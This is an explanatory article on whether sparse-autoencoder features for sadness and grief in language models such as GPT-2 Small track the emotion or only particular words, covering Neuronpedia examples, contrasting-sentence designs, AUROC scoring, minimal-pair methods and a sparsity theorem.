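# Whether Language-Model Features for Sadness and Loss Track the Concept or Only Specific Wording

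## What a sadness feature is, and two ways to read it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a language model as it processes text. One of its main subjects is the feature, a direction in the model's internal activity that is active on some kinds of text and inactive on the rest. Some features seem to represent sadness, grief or crying. Such a feature may respond to the emotional situation a text describes, or only to words such as "sad" and "tears", which usually appear in the same texts. A feature that responds only to these words would not activate on a description of a widower setting the table for two, but it would activate on the phrase "a sad excuse for a sandwich".

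GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a feature that fits both accounts. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages on individual features, lists it as number 15771 in layer 1 and gives two descriptions written by language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "mentions of emotions related to sadness and demoralization", and GPT-4o mini described it as occurrences of the word "Sad" and related terms for sorrow. The website also lists the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the feature makes the model more likely to write next. High on that list are "der" and "omas", which turn "Sad" into "Sadder" and into the start of "Sadomasochism", and " Pupp", probably from the Sad Puppies, a campaign to sway a science-fiction award. All three suit a feature for the string "Sad", but only "der" has anything to do with sorrow. The feature is active on 0.004 percent of tokens.

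GPT-3.5 Turbo does not always give the more emotional description. For feature 10657 in layer 2, which promotes nearly the same tokens, its explanation on Neuronpedia refers to the word "Sad", while GPT-4o mini's refers to sadness in general.

The evidence for feature 200 in layer 5 is less one-sided. Both of its Neuronpedia descriptions are about crying as an expression of emotion, and the tokens it promotes include " tears" and "stained", as in "tear-stained". They also include "stal" and "stals", which turn "cry" into "crystal" and "crystals".

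### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model handles text as a series of tokens. Many common words are single tokens, but GPT-2 splits "bereaved" into "bere" and a remainder. The model attaches a list of numbers to each token, which researchers call the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the list has 768 numbers, and twelve layers update it in turn by adding to those numbers. The attention part of each layer brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so at the word "mourning" the model has no access to what follows.

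Layer numbers start at 0, and the GPT-2 features here come from the stream as it enters the numbered layer. A layer 0 feature therefore depends only on the token and its position, while a layer 1 feature depends on the stream after layer 0 has updated it.

The 768 numbers can be read as the coordinates of a point in space. A feature is a direction in that space, and its strength at a token is roughly how far the point lies in that direction. Individual neurons make poor units of analysis because a model has to encode far more concepts than it has neurons, as *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) explains. Concepts therefore overlap, and a single neuron is often active for several unrelated ones.

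Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for finding better directions. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and gave the equations. Write **x** for the list of numbers at one token. The encoder computes the activity of feature *i*:

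$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

The product measures how well **x** matches the pattern that the feature reads. The bias $b^{enc}_i$ shifts the threshold, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero, so a weak match leaves the feature silent. The decoder then rebuilds the original list:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

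Each of the *F* features has its own direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their activity, on top of a fixed offset **c**. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. Multiplying by the length of the decoder direction stops the SAE from reducing the penalty without changing the reconstruction, which it could otherwise do by shrinking every activity and stretching every direction to match.

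Joseph Bloom trained the GPT-2 SAEs the same way, with an extra term to revive features that never became active. His post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, describes about 25,000 features per layer, learned from 300 million tokens of web text. On average, about 15 features are active per token at layer 1 and about 44 at layer 5.

The SAE is trained without labels, and its training loss does not refer to sadness. It learns features that help reconstruct the language model's activations with only a few features active at a time, which often favors particular words over situations. A person or another language model names a feature "sadness" after training.

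In the equations, the encoder weights determine when a feature is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the stream. The promoted tokens come from the decoder direction, so they are only indirect evidence of when the feature is active. A feature that pushes the model toward "crystal" probably has something to do with the string "cry", but the promoted token alone doesn't show that "cry" activates it.

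### Features, probes and emotion vectors

Researchers also look for sadness with two other tools, and results for one do not carry over automatically to another.

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on labelled examples. In the usual linear form, described in *A is for Absorption* (2024), logistic regression finds weights **w** and a constant *b* such that the score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ is high for texts with one label, say "sad", and low for the others. Researchers decide what the probe should detect when they choose the labels, but the probe can use anything that separates the two groups of texts, including sad words.

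In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. They computed each emotion vector by averaging the model's activity over the stories for that emotion and subtracting the average across emotions. The sadness vector therefore points from the typical emotional story toward the typical sad one. The researchers sometimes call these vectors "emotion probes" when they measure activity along them, though they used no classifier.

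Suppose now that a probe separates sad texts from others almost perfectly. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a sadness feature. Substituting the decoder equation into the probe's score shows what is wrong with this. Up to the reconstruction error,

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b \approx \text{constant} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

The probe's score is a weighted sum over all active features. It can be high for three sad texts because a "mourning" feature is active in the first, a "funeral" feature in the second and a "tears" feature in the third, even if no single feature is active in all three. One feature can replace the probe only if its own term accounts for the score across the whole range of sad texts.

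Measurements on a simpler concept show that this gap is real. The standard test case is the first letter of a word. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, looks for words that a probe classifies correctly even though the main features for that letter supply less of the probe's direction than the residual stream contains. The cause is often absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases, leaving the general one inactive or nearly inactive. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with ten words that start with S, in which the main feature is active on seven and other features cover the remaining three. A probe could classify all ten correctly. If a "grief" feature absorbs part of a "sadness" feature in the same way, the sadness feature will miss clear cases of bereavement that the model represents well. This parallel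 is only a guess, because first letters are very different from emotions.

A fairer comparison is to find the single feature that best predicts the label and score it alone as a classifier. *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls this k-sparse probing with k = 1. Even a poor score would be weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because an SAE can miss concepts the model knows. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but their largest SAE, with about 34 million features, had features for only about 60 percent of them.

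### Readings between the word and the concept

The GPT-2 features alone fall into more than the two categories that "concept or wording" suggests. At one end, feature 11209 in layer 0 is for a single word form. On Neuronpedia, it promotes "Cry" and "cry" much more strongly than the next tokens, "Scream", "Crystal" and "Crypt". Feature 23100 in layer 1 has a description about "expressions of sadness or burdensome experiences", but the tokens that Neuronpedia lists for it include " saddle", "bags" and "ening". These look like parts of "saddlebags" and "saddening", and the burden in the description may well have come from text about people who were saddled with something.

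A feature can also cover a family of synonyms. Neuronpedia shows where a GPT-2 feature for "grief or mourning" is active, token by token. Its highest value, 33.86, is on "mourning" in a sentence about a mourning dove. The second highest, 33.01, is in a sentence about women in Gaza mourning two deaths. The dove example is weaker evidence that the feature tracks wording than it seems, because the model processes "mourning" before it reaches "dove". But the preceding words, about something "too light-colored", don't suggest bereavement.

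A clearer example is a painting called *Le Jeu de Mourre*. The token "Mour" in its title reaches 20.54, close to the 21.75 for the same token in "National Day of Mourning", even though the model could use the preceding French words as context. Context does seem to have some effect, since "Good grief" gets 17.75, the lowest of the seven listed uses of "grief". Activity also varies across words, from about 20 for "sorrow" and about 15 for "condolences" to 11 for "sadness", 5 for "vigil" and below 4 for "angst". One would expect this gradient from a feature for words about mourning, with the closest synonyms strongest.

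A feature could also track topic, since texts about death and illness share a vocabulary of funerals, hospices and diagnoses whether or not anybody is sad. One feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has the Neuronpedia description "references to funerals and memorial services", which fits an obituary and an undertaker's price list equally well.

A feature could also respond to general unpleasantness, which is broader still. Neuronpedia has differing descriptions of feature 4350 in layer 2 of GPT-2, one about disappointment and sadness and another about injustice and social issues. The feature is active on 4.3 percent of tokens, about a thousand times as often as feature 15771, so whatever it responds to is much more common than sadness.

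Other readings concern events and people rather than tone. A feature might respond to a loss that has happened, even if no one is sad about it, and not to sadness without a loss. Neuronpedia gives three descriptions of one feature in the larger Gemma-2-9B: loss and emotional struggle, sadness or grief, and grief and mourning. The tokens it promotes include the German "Trauer" and the French "deuil", so it isn't tied to an English string, but this doesn't show whether it responds to the event or the emotion. A feature might also follow one character's sadness, staying active while the text is about her and becoming inactive when it turns to her cheerful brother. This is a demanding standard, and Sofroniew and colleagues report that their emotion vectors do not by themselves persistently track any particular character's emotional state.

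The readings come apart on suitable sentences:

| Reading | Would be active on | Would be silent on |
|---|---|---|
| One word form | "a sad excuse for a sandwich" | "she was grieving" |
| A family of synonyms | "Good grief, it's late" | "he set two places, then put one plate back" |
| Funeral and illness vocabulary | "the undertaker raised his prices" | "she cried when her friend moved away" |
| General unpleasantness | "the landlord shouted at them" | "the undertaker repainted his sign" |
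| A loss that has happened | "the widow laughed at the joke" | "he woke up sad for no reason" |
| One character's sadness | "Ana hid her face" | "Ben, beside her, whistled a tune" |

A single feature can fit several rows. In Gemma-2-9B, feature 454 in layer 21 promotes the Indonesian "sedih", a crying emoji and the German "Trauer", which suggests that it tracks meaning across languages. But it also promotes the surname "Sadler", tenth on Neuronpedia's list, which suggests that it tracks spelling too.

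A sadness feature in Claude 3 Sonnet falls nearer the semantic end. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished text in which John says he wants to be alone right now, followed by "John feels". The two features that most increased the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" were one for the need or desire to be alone and one labelled "Sadness". A feature for the word "alone" was among the most active on the prompt but was not one of these two. The prompt contains no word for sadness, so the sadness feature can activate without one. But the model writes "sad" next, so the feature might instead represent being about to write that word, and a single prompt cannot rule this out.

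### Why the strongest examples cannot decide

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they share. Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions mostly come from this procedure. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a GPT model is given the top activations and generates a description of what the feature seems to be about. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, notes that most such methods leave out the tokens a feature promotes, so a feature that promotes " saddle" can end up with a description about sadness.

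People who write about grief usually use words for grief, which makes it hard to tell from a feature's top examples whether it tracks the emotion or the words. If nearly every strongly sad text in a collection contains a sad word, a feature for the word and a feature for the emotion will produce almost the same list of top examples, and the list gives no reason to prefer one reading over the other. The top texts for the Claude sadness feature, for example, include someone "drenched in sorrow", a child who is "so sad", and a woman who is mourning her husband. Each text describes a sad situation and contains a word for sadness or grief.

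A description can include things the feature could not detect. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo described feature 22086 in layer 0 of GPT-2 as names of people or brands "related to sad events or topics". At that point the residual stream contains only the token and its position, so events in the surrounding text cannot affect the feature. GPT-4o mini described it as the word "Sad" with names attached, which is much closer to what the feature could detect.

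Researchers have known about the general problem for some time. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, and found that a neuron's top sentences showed a clear pattern within each dataset, but that the pattern could differ between datasets. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that even for the 0.6 percent of neurons that GPT-4 itself rated as well explained, the explanations were far from faithful. Both studies concern neurons, which are harder to describe than SAE features, so the failure rate may not transfer to features. But for features too, top examples give a correlational explanation of activity and not a causal one, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out.

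Top examples also mainly help measure specificity, which is how rarely a feature is active when its supposed concept is absent. They do this only for strong activations. They provide almost no evidence about sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present, because they exclude texts about the concept that don't activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept.

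Texts that contain the word without the emotion, or the emotion without the word, can help show which of the two a feature tracks. Such texts are uncommon in ordinary writing, so researchers compose them, covering all four combinations of word and emotion, each present or absent. Neuronpedia's feature pages have a box for testing these texts, where anyone can type a sentence and see the feature's activity at each token. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that the box is included because the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading.

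## How contrasting sentences separate meaning from wording

The four combinations of word and emotion form a two-by-two design, and researchers compare how active a feature is on the sentences in each cell.

| Cell | Emotion word | Sadness | Example sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and sad | present | present | "When her dog died, Maya was sad for weeks"; "At his brother's grave he was in tears" |
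| Word only | present | absent | "The crossword clue for seven across was 'sad'"; "He was chopping onions, and soon he was in tears"; "As lunches go, it was a sad excuse for a sandwich" |
| Sad only | absent | present | "The widow laid two places at the table, then put one plate back" |
| Neither | absent | absent | "The waiter laid two places at the table, then put one plate back" |

Only the word-only and sad-only sentences can distinguish a feature for the word "sad" from a feature for sadness, because both features should be active when the word and the emotion are both present and inactive when neither is. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for a feature's description in a similar way in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They count selected activating examples as weak evidence and correct predictions on unseen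 positive and negative examples as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives, which resemble the concept but are not cases of it. For sadness, the word-only sentences are hard negatives.

Sentences that use a sadness word without describing sadness are easy to write badly. In "a sad excuse for a sandwich", the model has read only "a" when it reaches "sad", so even a feature for the emotion might be active there. Mentioning lunch first gives the model some context before it reaches "sad". The researcher also has to decide what the feature is supposed to track. A sentence about a cook crying from onions is a negative example for sadness but a positive one for crying.

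*Whether, Not Which* (2026) argues that separating an emotion from its vocabulary requires texts that convey the emotion without emotion words. But removing those words from the sad-only cell leaves many others that often appear alongside them. The two table-laying sentences, for example, differ in a single word, so a feature for "widow" would separate them perfectly even if it did not track sadness.

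Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well this leftover vocabulary identifies a story's emotion. The method averaged the static word vectors in each story, which ignores word order and gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. The stories covered twelve emotions and were written from a prompt that banned the emotion's name and direct synonyms. On topics held back for testing, a story about a given emotion outscored a story about another emotion 84 to 88 percent of the time. So a feature can do well on sad-only texts without tracking anything beyond word associations.

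One way to control for word choice is to build both sentences from the same words, as in "They lost the boy but saved the boat" and "They lost the boat but saved the boy". Their averaged word vectors are identical, so a feature that separates them must depend on how the model combines the words. A feature that detects only the phrase "lost the boy" would also separate them, so a test needs pairs from many different situations.

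### Word effects and meaning effects

Three invented features show how to read the results. Each number, also invented, is a feature's average activity over the sentences in one cell.

| | Word and sad | Word only | Sad only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Feature B | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Feature C | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Write $a_{ws}$, $a_w$, $a_s$ and $a_0$ for the four averages, in the order of the columns. The word effect is the change that comes from adding the word, averaged over sad and non-sad sentences. The meaning effect is the change that comes from adding the sadness, averaged over sentences with and without the word:

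$$\text{word effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{ws}-a_s)+(a_w-a_0)\right]$$

$$\text{meaning effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{ws}-a_w)+(a_s-a_0)\right]$$

Feature A's word effect is [(6.0 − 0.4) + (5.5 − 0.1)] / 2 = (5.6 + 5.4) / 2 = 5.5. Its meaning effect is [(6.0 − 5.5) + (0.4 − 0.1)] / 2 = (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.4. Because the word effect is much larger, Feature A is a word detector.

For Feature B, the word effect is [(6.0 − 4.6) + (0.8 − 0.2)] / 2 = (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.0, and the meaning effect is [(6.0 − 0.8) + (4.6 − 0.2)] / 2 = (5.2 + 4.4) / 2 = 4.8. Feature B responds mostly to the situation and modestly to the word.

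Feature C has a word effect of (5.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 3.05 and a meaning effect of (5.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 2.85. Those two averages suggest a feature that responds moderately to the word and moderately to the sadness, yet it barely responds to either alone. The interaction, which is the difference between the word's effect in sad sentences and its effect in the others, brings this out:

$$\text{interaction} = (a_{ws}-a_s)-(a_w-a_0)$$

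The difference is 5.7 − 0.4 = 5.3 for Feature C, compared with 0.2 for Feature A and 0.8 for Feature B. Feature C activates only when both the word and the sadness are present. This suggests that it tracks one sense of the word, so "sad" activates the feature when the word means "unhappy" but not when it means "pathetic".

A feature that adds up two separate clues, without distinguishing between senses of the word, can produce nearly the same pattern because of the SAE's cutoff. Suppose the word "sad" adds 5.5 to the feature's input, a sad situation also adds 5.5, and the bias subtracts 5.0. The feature's activation is then 0.5 with either clue alone, 6.0 with both, and zero with neither, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. A sentence that uses the wrong sense in a sad setting would distinguish the two kinds of feature: "At his wife's wake, someone handed him a sad excuse for a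 sandwich." At "sad", a feature for the unhappy sense should be nearly inactive, while one that adds up clues should be strongly active.

Some SAE features separate word senses. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a shared word's most active feature is the same in both sentences of a pair, using 1,112 pairs, half with the same sense of the word and half with different senses. For "space" in GPT-2 Small, the top feature in a sentence about astronauts promotes "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". In a sentence about a gap between someone's teeth, the top feature promotes "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", but also "shuttle".

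The same feature has to activate when the sense is the same, and different features have to activate when the senses differ. Checking only for different features isn't enough, because Minegishi and colleagues also found that an SAE with random activity gets the highest possible score on that half of the test.

Many searches for emotion features use only two of the four cells. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) looked for features that were strongly active on emotional text but not on neutral text, using eight emotions, and kept 310 of 16,384. If the emotional texts contain emotion words, this amounts to subtracting the neither cell from the word-and-sad cell. The result is 5.9 for Feature A, 5.8 for B and 5.9 for C, so the search would keep all three without distinguishing them.

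*CE-Bench* (2025) compares two contrasting stories about the same subject. It averages each feature's activity over each story and scores the SAE by the largest difference. Because the stories share a subject, the subject can't explain that difference. But stories that describe a subject differently usually also use different words, so the difference could come from the meaning or the wording.

Using only one cell is even worse. Suppose someone looks for happiness features in GPT-2 Small by writing five sentences such as "I passed the exam and I'm so happy", recording every feature at the token "happy", and keeping the three with the highest averages. A feature for the string "happy" could top this list as easily as a feature for happiness. Repeating the search with "excited" and keeping the features common to both lists may not isolate positive emotion in general either. If both sets of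 sentences use "I'm so", the shared features could just as well be for an adjective after "so".

### Which token to read

A feature has a separate activity at every token, so each number in the invented table requires a rule for reducing a sentence to one value. Reading the feature at the emotion word works for only half the table, because the "sad-only" and "neither" sentences have no such word.

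Many probing studies read activations at the last token instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) does this to make sure the relevant information has already appeared, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reads them at the final period. This choice favors features that stay active after the relevant words. A feature that detects the word "sad" may be back at zero by the period in all four cells, and would then look inactive.

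Researchers can also combine a feature's activations across all tokens by taking the maximum or the mean, and this choice can change which feature appears stronger. Consider two invented features on sentences of ten tokens. A word feature reaches 5.5 at "sad" and is zero elsewhere, so its maximum is 5.5 and its mean is 0.55. A situation feature stays at 2.0 over the last five tokens of a sad-only sentence and is zero before that, so its maximum is 2.0 and its mean is 1.0. The word feature is almost three times as strong as the situation feature by the maximum, but only slightly more than half as strong by the mean.

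There are reasonable arguments both for taking a feature's maximum activation across a text and for summing or averaging its activations. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, take the maximum because it is less sensitive to text length and to repetitions of the same cue. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, point out that many SAE features detect specific words or syntactic patterns at only a few positions. When they listed the top features for a chatbot's reply, summing over tokens picked out high-level traits of the reply far more reliably than taking the maximum. They judged this by inspecting the lists, but *AbsTopK* (2025) also found a small advantage for the mean in tasks such as classifying a text's topic or sentiment.

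For sadness, scoring features by their maximum activation probably makes word detectors look stronger, while scoring by the mean favors features that respond over a longer stretch of text. If a feature counts as semantic under one rule and lexical under the other, researchers should report both results.

A feature's maximum activation is less sensitive to sentence length than the sum, but it still tends to rise with length. Suppose a feature has a 1 percent chance of a stray activation at each token, independently of the others. The chance of at least one stray activation is about 10 percent in a ten-token sentence (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 33 percent in a forty-token sentence. Conveying grief without naming it usually takes more words than "she was sad". If the sad-only sentences are longer than the neither sentences, stray activations alone will produce an apparent effect of meaning. The mean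 has the opposite bias for a word detector, because a longer sentence averages its single peak over more tokens. Matching sentence lengths across cells removes both problems.

The first token needs separate treatment because language models often have extreme activity there that has little to do with the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 97 percent of the variance in activity in the middle of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out the first position reduces this to 3 percent. A maximum that includes the first token could therefore be much the same large value for every sentence, whichever cell it belongs to. Leaving out the token doesn't help with every model, though, and in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B the dominant direction still accounts for 99.7 percent of the variance.

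### Thresholds and AUROC

Researchers often record only whether a feature is active, and the answer depends on the threshold. With the invented averages for Feature B, four thresholds give four different verdicts:

| Threshold | Cells where Feature B counts as active | What it would seem to track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | all four | nothing in particular |
| 0.5 | word and sad, word only, sad only | the word or the sadness |
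| 1.0 | word and sad, sad only | the sadness |
| 5.0 | word and sad | the word and the sadness together |

AUROC avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Barenholtz's 84 to 88 percent is an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. With positive scores $p_i$ and negative scores $q_j$, the formula counts wins over all pairs, with a tie as half a win:

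$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of pairs } (p_i, q_j)}$$

Suppose a feature scores 4.6, 2.1 and 0.0 on three sad-only sentences, and 3.0, 0.8, 0.0 and 0.0 on four word-only sentences. Each of the 3 × 4 = 12 pairs adds 1 point if the sad-only sentence scores higher and half a point if the scores tie. The 4.6 is higher than all four word-only scores, for 4 points. The 2.1 is higher than all but the 3.0, for 3 points. The 0.0 ties with the two zeros, for 1 point. The AUROC is therefore 8/12, or about 0.67. Ties matter more for SAE features than for most classifiers because SAE features are exactly zero on most text.

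AUROC still depends on which cells supply the examples. Suppose every sentence's activation equals its cell's average. If the word-and-sad sentences are the positives and the neither sentences are the negatives, Features A, B and C all get 1.0. With sad-only positives and word-only negatives, Feature B still gets 1.0, but Feature A drops to 0.0.

Pooling the cells can be misleading. If all sad sentences are positives and all the others negatives, the sad cell has the higher Feature A average in three of the four comparisons between cells. 6.0 is higher than both 5.5 and 0.1, while 0.4 is higher than 0.1 but lower than 5.5. The AUROC is therefore 0.75 for a feature that is almost purely a word detector, and a third of that score comes from the trivial gap between 0.4 and 0.1. Because AUROC uses only the order of the scores, not their size, it is best to report it for each pair of cells, next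 to the averages.

Ma and colleagues use AUROC as a check on Cohen's *d*, which, unlike AUROC, takes the size of score differences into account. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the average scores on positive and negative texts, divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures the spread within the two groups. Neither measure corrects for poorly chosen texts. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "wait", which can score highly as a "reasoning feature" because models often write "wait" when they reason. They treat a high score as a hypothesis and test it by inserting the tokens that activate the feature most strongly into other text and by rewriting the examples.

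### Choosing on one set of sentences and testing on another

A researcher who starts without a particular feature in mind has to search through thousands of them (about 25,000 per layer in GPT-2 Small), and some will match the labels by chance. If an irrelevant feature is equally likely to be higher on the sad or neutral version of a sentence, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being higher on the sad version in all ten of ten pairs. About 24 irrelevant features per layer would then match perfectly, although the real number would be smaller because most features are inactive on both versions. On five new pairs, only 1 in 32 of these features would match perfectly again, which leaves fewer than one on average.

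*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes correlating features with labels as the most direct way to validate them, but says the method suffers badly from multiple testing. Reporting the top features' scores on the same sentences used to select them makes the problem worse. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which the researcher uses the same data to choose what to test and then to test it.

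The remedy is to split the sentences beforehand. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) applies SAEs for GPT-2 Small and other models to pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using 80 percent of the pairs for tuning and 20 percent for the test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60 percent of its text to train the SAE, 20 percent to score features and 20 percent to judge the selected ones. Picking the most selective features left too little data for its planned experiment, because the top tokens of the first twelve features occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text. Researchers who compose their own sentences can avoid this shortage by writing as many as the test requires.

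If sentences about widows appear in both the set used to select a feature and the set used to test it, a feature for "widow" will pass both. Using different situations in each set, such as bereaved spouses for selection and a cancelled adoption for testing, is a better check on whether the feature generalizes.

### Minimal pairs in LinguaLens

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used minimal pairs to score SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B for 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, ranging from past-tense endings to politeness and metaphor. Each phenomenon has 50 sentences that contain it, each with a counterfactual version in which the smallest possible edit removes the phenomenon but preserves the meaning. For example, to remove "be" as a linking verb, "My grandmother was a nurse" becomes "My grandmother worked as a nurse".

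For feature *k* and sentence *s*, let $a_k^{(1)}$ be the activity on the original and $a_k^{(0)}$ the activity on the counterfactual. The effect of the phenomenon is the difference, which they average over all *N* pairs:

$$\tau_k(s) = a_k^{(1)} - a_k^{(0)}, \qquad \text{EALE}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_k(s_i)$$

They keep the quarter of the features with the largest average effects in either direction. For these they record whether the feature is on, $Z_k = 1$, or off, $Z_k = 0$, and compute two probabilities:

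$$\text{PS}_k = \Pr\left[Z_k^{(1)}=1 \mid Z_k^{(0)}=0\right], \qquad \text{PN}_k = \Pr\left[Z_k^{(0)}=0 \mid Z_k^{(1)}=1\right]$$

PS, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that adding the phenomenon turns the feature on when it was off. PN, the probability of necessity, is the chance that removing the phenomenon turns the feature off when it was on. The final score, Feature Representation Confidence (FRC), is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low:

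$$\text{FRC}_k = \frac{2\,\text{PS}_k\,\text{PN}_k}{\text{PS}_k+\text{PN}_k}$$

In an invented set of ten pairs, the feature is on for the original and off for the counterfactual in six pairs, off for both in three, and on for both in one. The feature is off for nine counterfactuals and on for six of their originals, so PS is 6/9, or 0.67. It is on for seven originals and off for six of their counterfactuals, so PN is 6/7, or 0.86. The FRC is 0.75.

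Jing and colleagues then used GPT-4o to judge which of the ten features with the highest FRC encode the phenomenon. Linguists reviewed 290 of these judgments and agreed with 279. The selected features had an average FRC of 0.78 for English semantic phenomena and 0.82 for English syntax. These averages are probably somewhat too high, because Jing and colleagues used the same sentence pairs to rank the features and to calculate the averages.

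The published rule counts a feature as on when its activity is at or above its median over the corpus. If a feature is inactive on most text, its median is zero, so the rule would count it as on everywhere. PN would then be zero and PS would be undefined. The reported scores are very different, so the actual calculation presumably used a stricter cutoff.

For sadness, the main difficulty is that the edit must preserve the meaning. Removing "sad" from a sentence while keeping the situation sad compares the cell that has both the word and a sad situation with the cell that has only the sad situation. The difference is 5.6 for Feature A, 1.4 for Feature B and 5.7 for Feature C, so the method would rank the word detector far above the feature that tracks sadness. That ranking is correct when searching for a linguistic form but wrong when searching for an emotion. Lamsiyah and colleagues state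 the general rule that a control has to preserve whatever the claim says should make no difference. A claim about sadness therefore also requires the opposite edit, which keeps the word and changes the situation.

Jing and colleagues added controls by testing three features on related phenomena. A feature for adversativity, the kind of contrast that "but" expresses, was active on 76 of 80 adversative sentences. It was active on none of the 80 sentences in each of four control groups, one each for sequence, cause, parallel and condition, so it doesn't respond to every kind of link between clauses. But a feature for the words "but" and "however" could easily produce the same results. To rule that out, the controls would have to include "but" without a contrast, as in "the work was all but finished".

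## Why sparse autoencoders often learn particular words

Even when a language model represents grief well, its SAE can learn features for the words "grief", "tears" and "funeral" but none for the emotion. SAE training makes this likely because the sparsity penalty is greatest for anything that takes many small contributions to represent, and because common words account for much of the activity that the SAE has to reconstruct.

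### The sparsity theorem

Ma and colleagues prove a theorem about a behavior that comes with a stable cue, such as reasoning that comes with the word "wait". Everything else about the behavior varies from text to text. In their model, the activity on such a text is

$$\mathbf{x} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}, \qquad \mathbf{g} = \xi_2\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + \xi_k\mathbf{v}_k$$

The *k* directions $\mathbf{v}_1,\dots,\mathbf{v}_k$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The cue lies along $\mathbf{v}_1$ with strength *a* ≥ 0. The variation **g** spreads over the other *k* − 1 directions. Each $\xi_i$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(*k* − 1), so the average squared length of **g** is 1 however many directions there are. The positive number *b* scales **g**, so the scaled variation has an average energy (squared length) of *b*².

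The code consists of one number $z_i$ per direction, chosen to minimize

$$\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i\mathbf{v}_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}|z_i|$$

This has the same form as the SAE loss, with λ as the weight of the penalty. Because the directions are perpendicular, the problem splits into a separate problem for each direction. Let $x_i$ be the component of **x** along $\mathbf{v}_i$. The best $z_i$ is $x_i$ moved toward zero by λ/2, or zero if $x_i$ is within λ/2 of zero.

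The cue is a single large number, so it loses little: its code is *a* − λ/2, or zero if *a* is smaller than λ/2. The rest consists of many small numbers with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, and most of them disappear if that size is well below λ/2. The theorem limits how much of their energy survives on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z_2^2+\dots+z_k^2\right]\;\le\; b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

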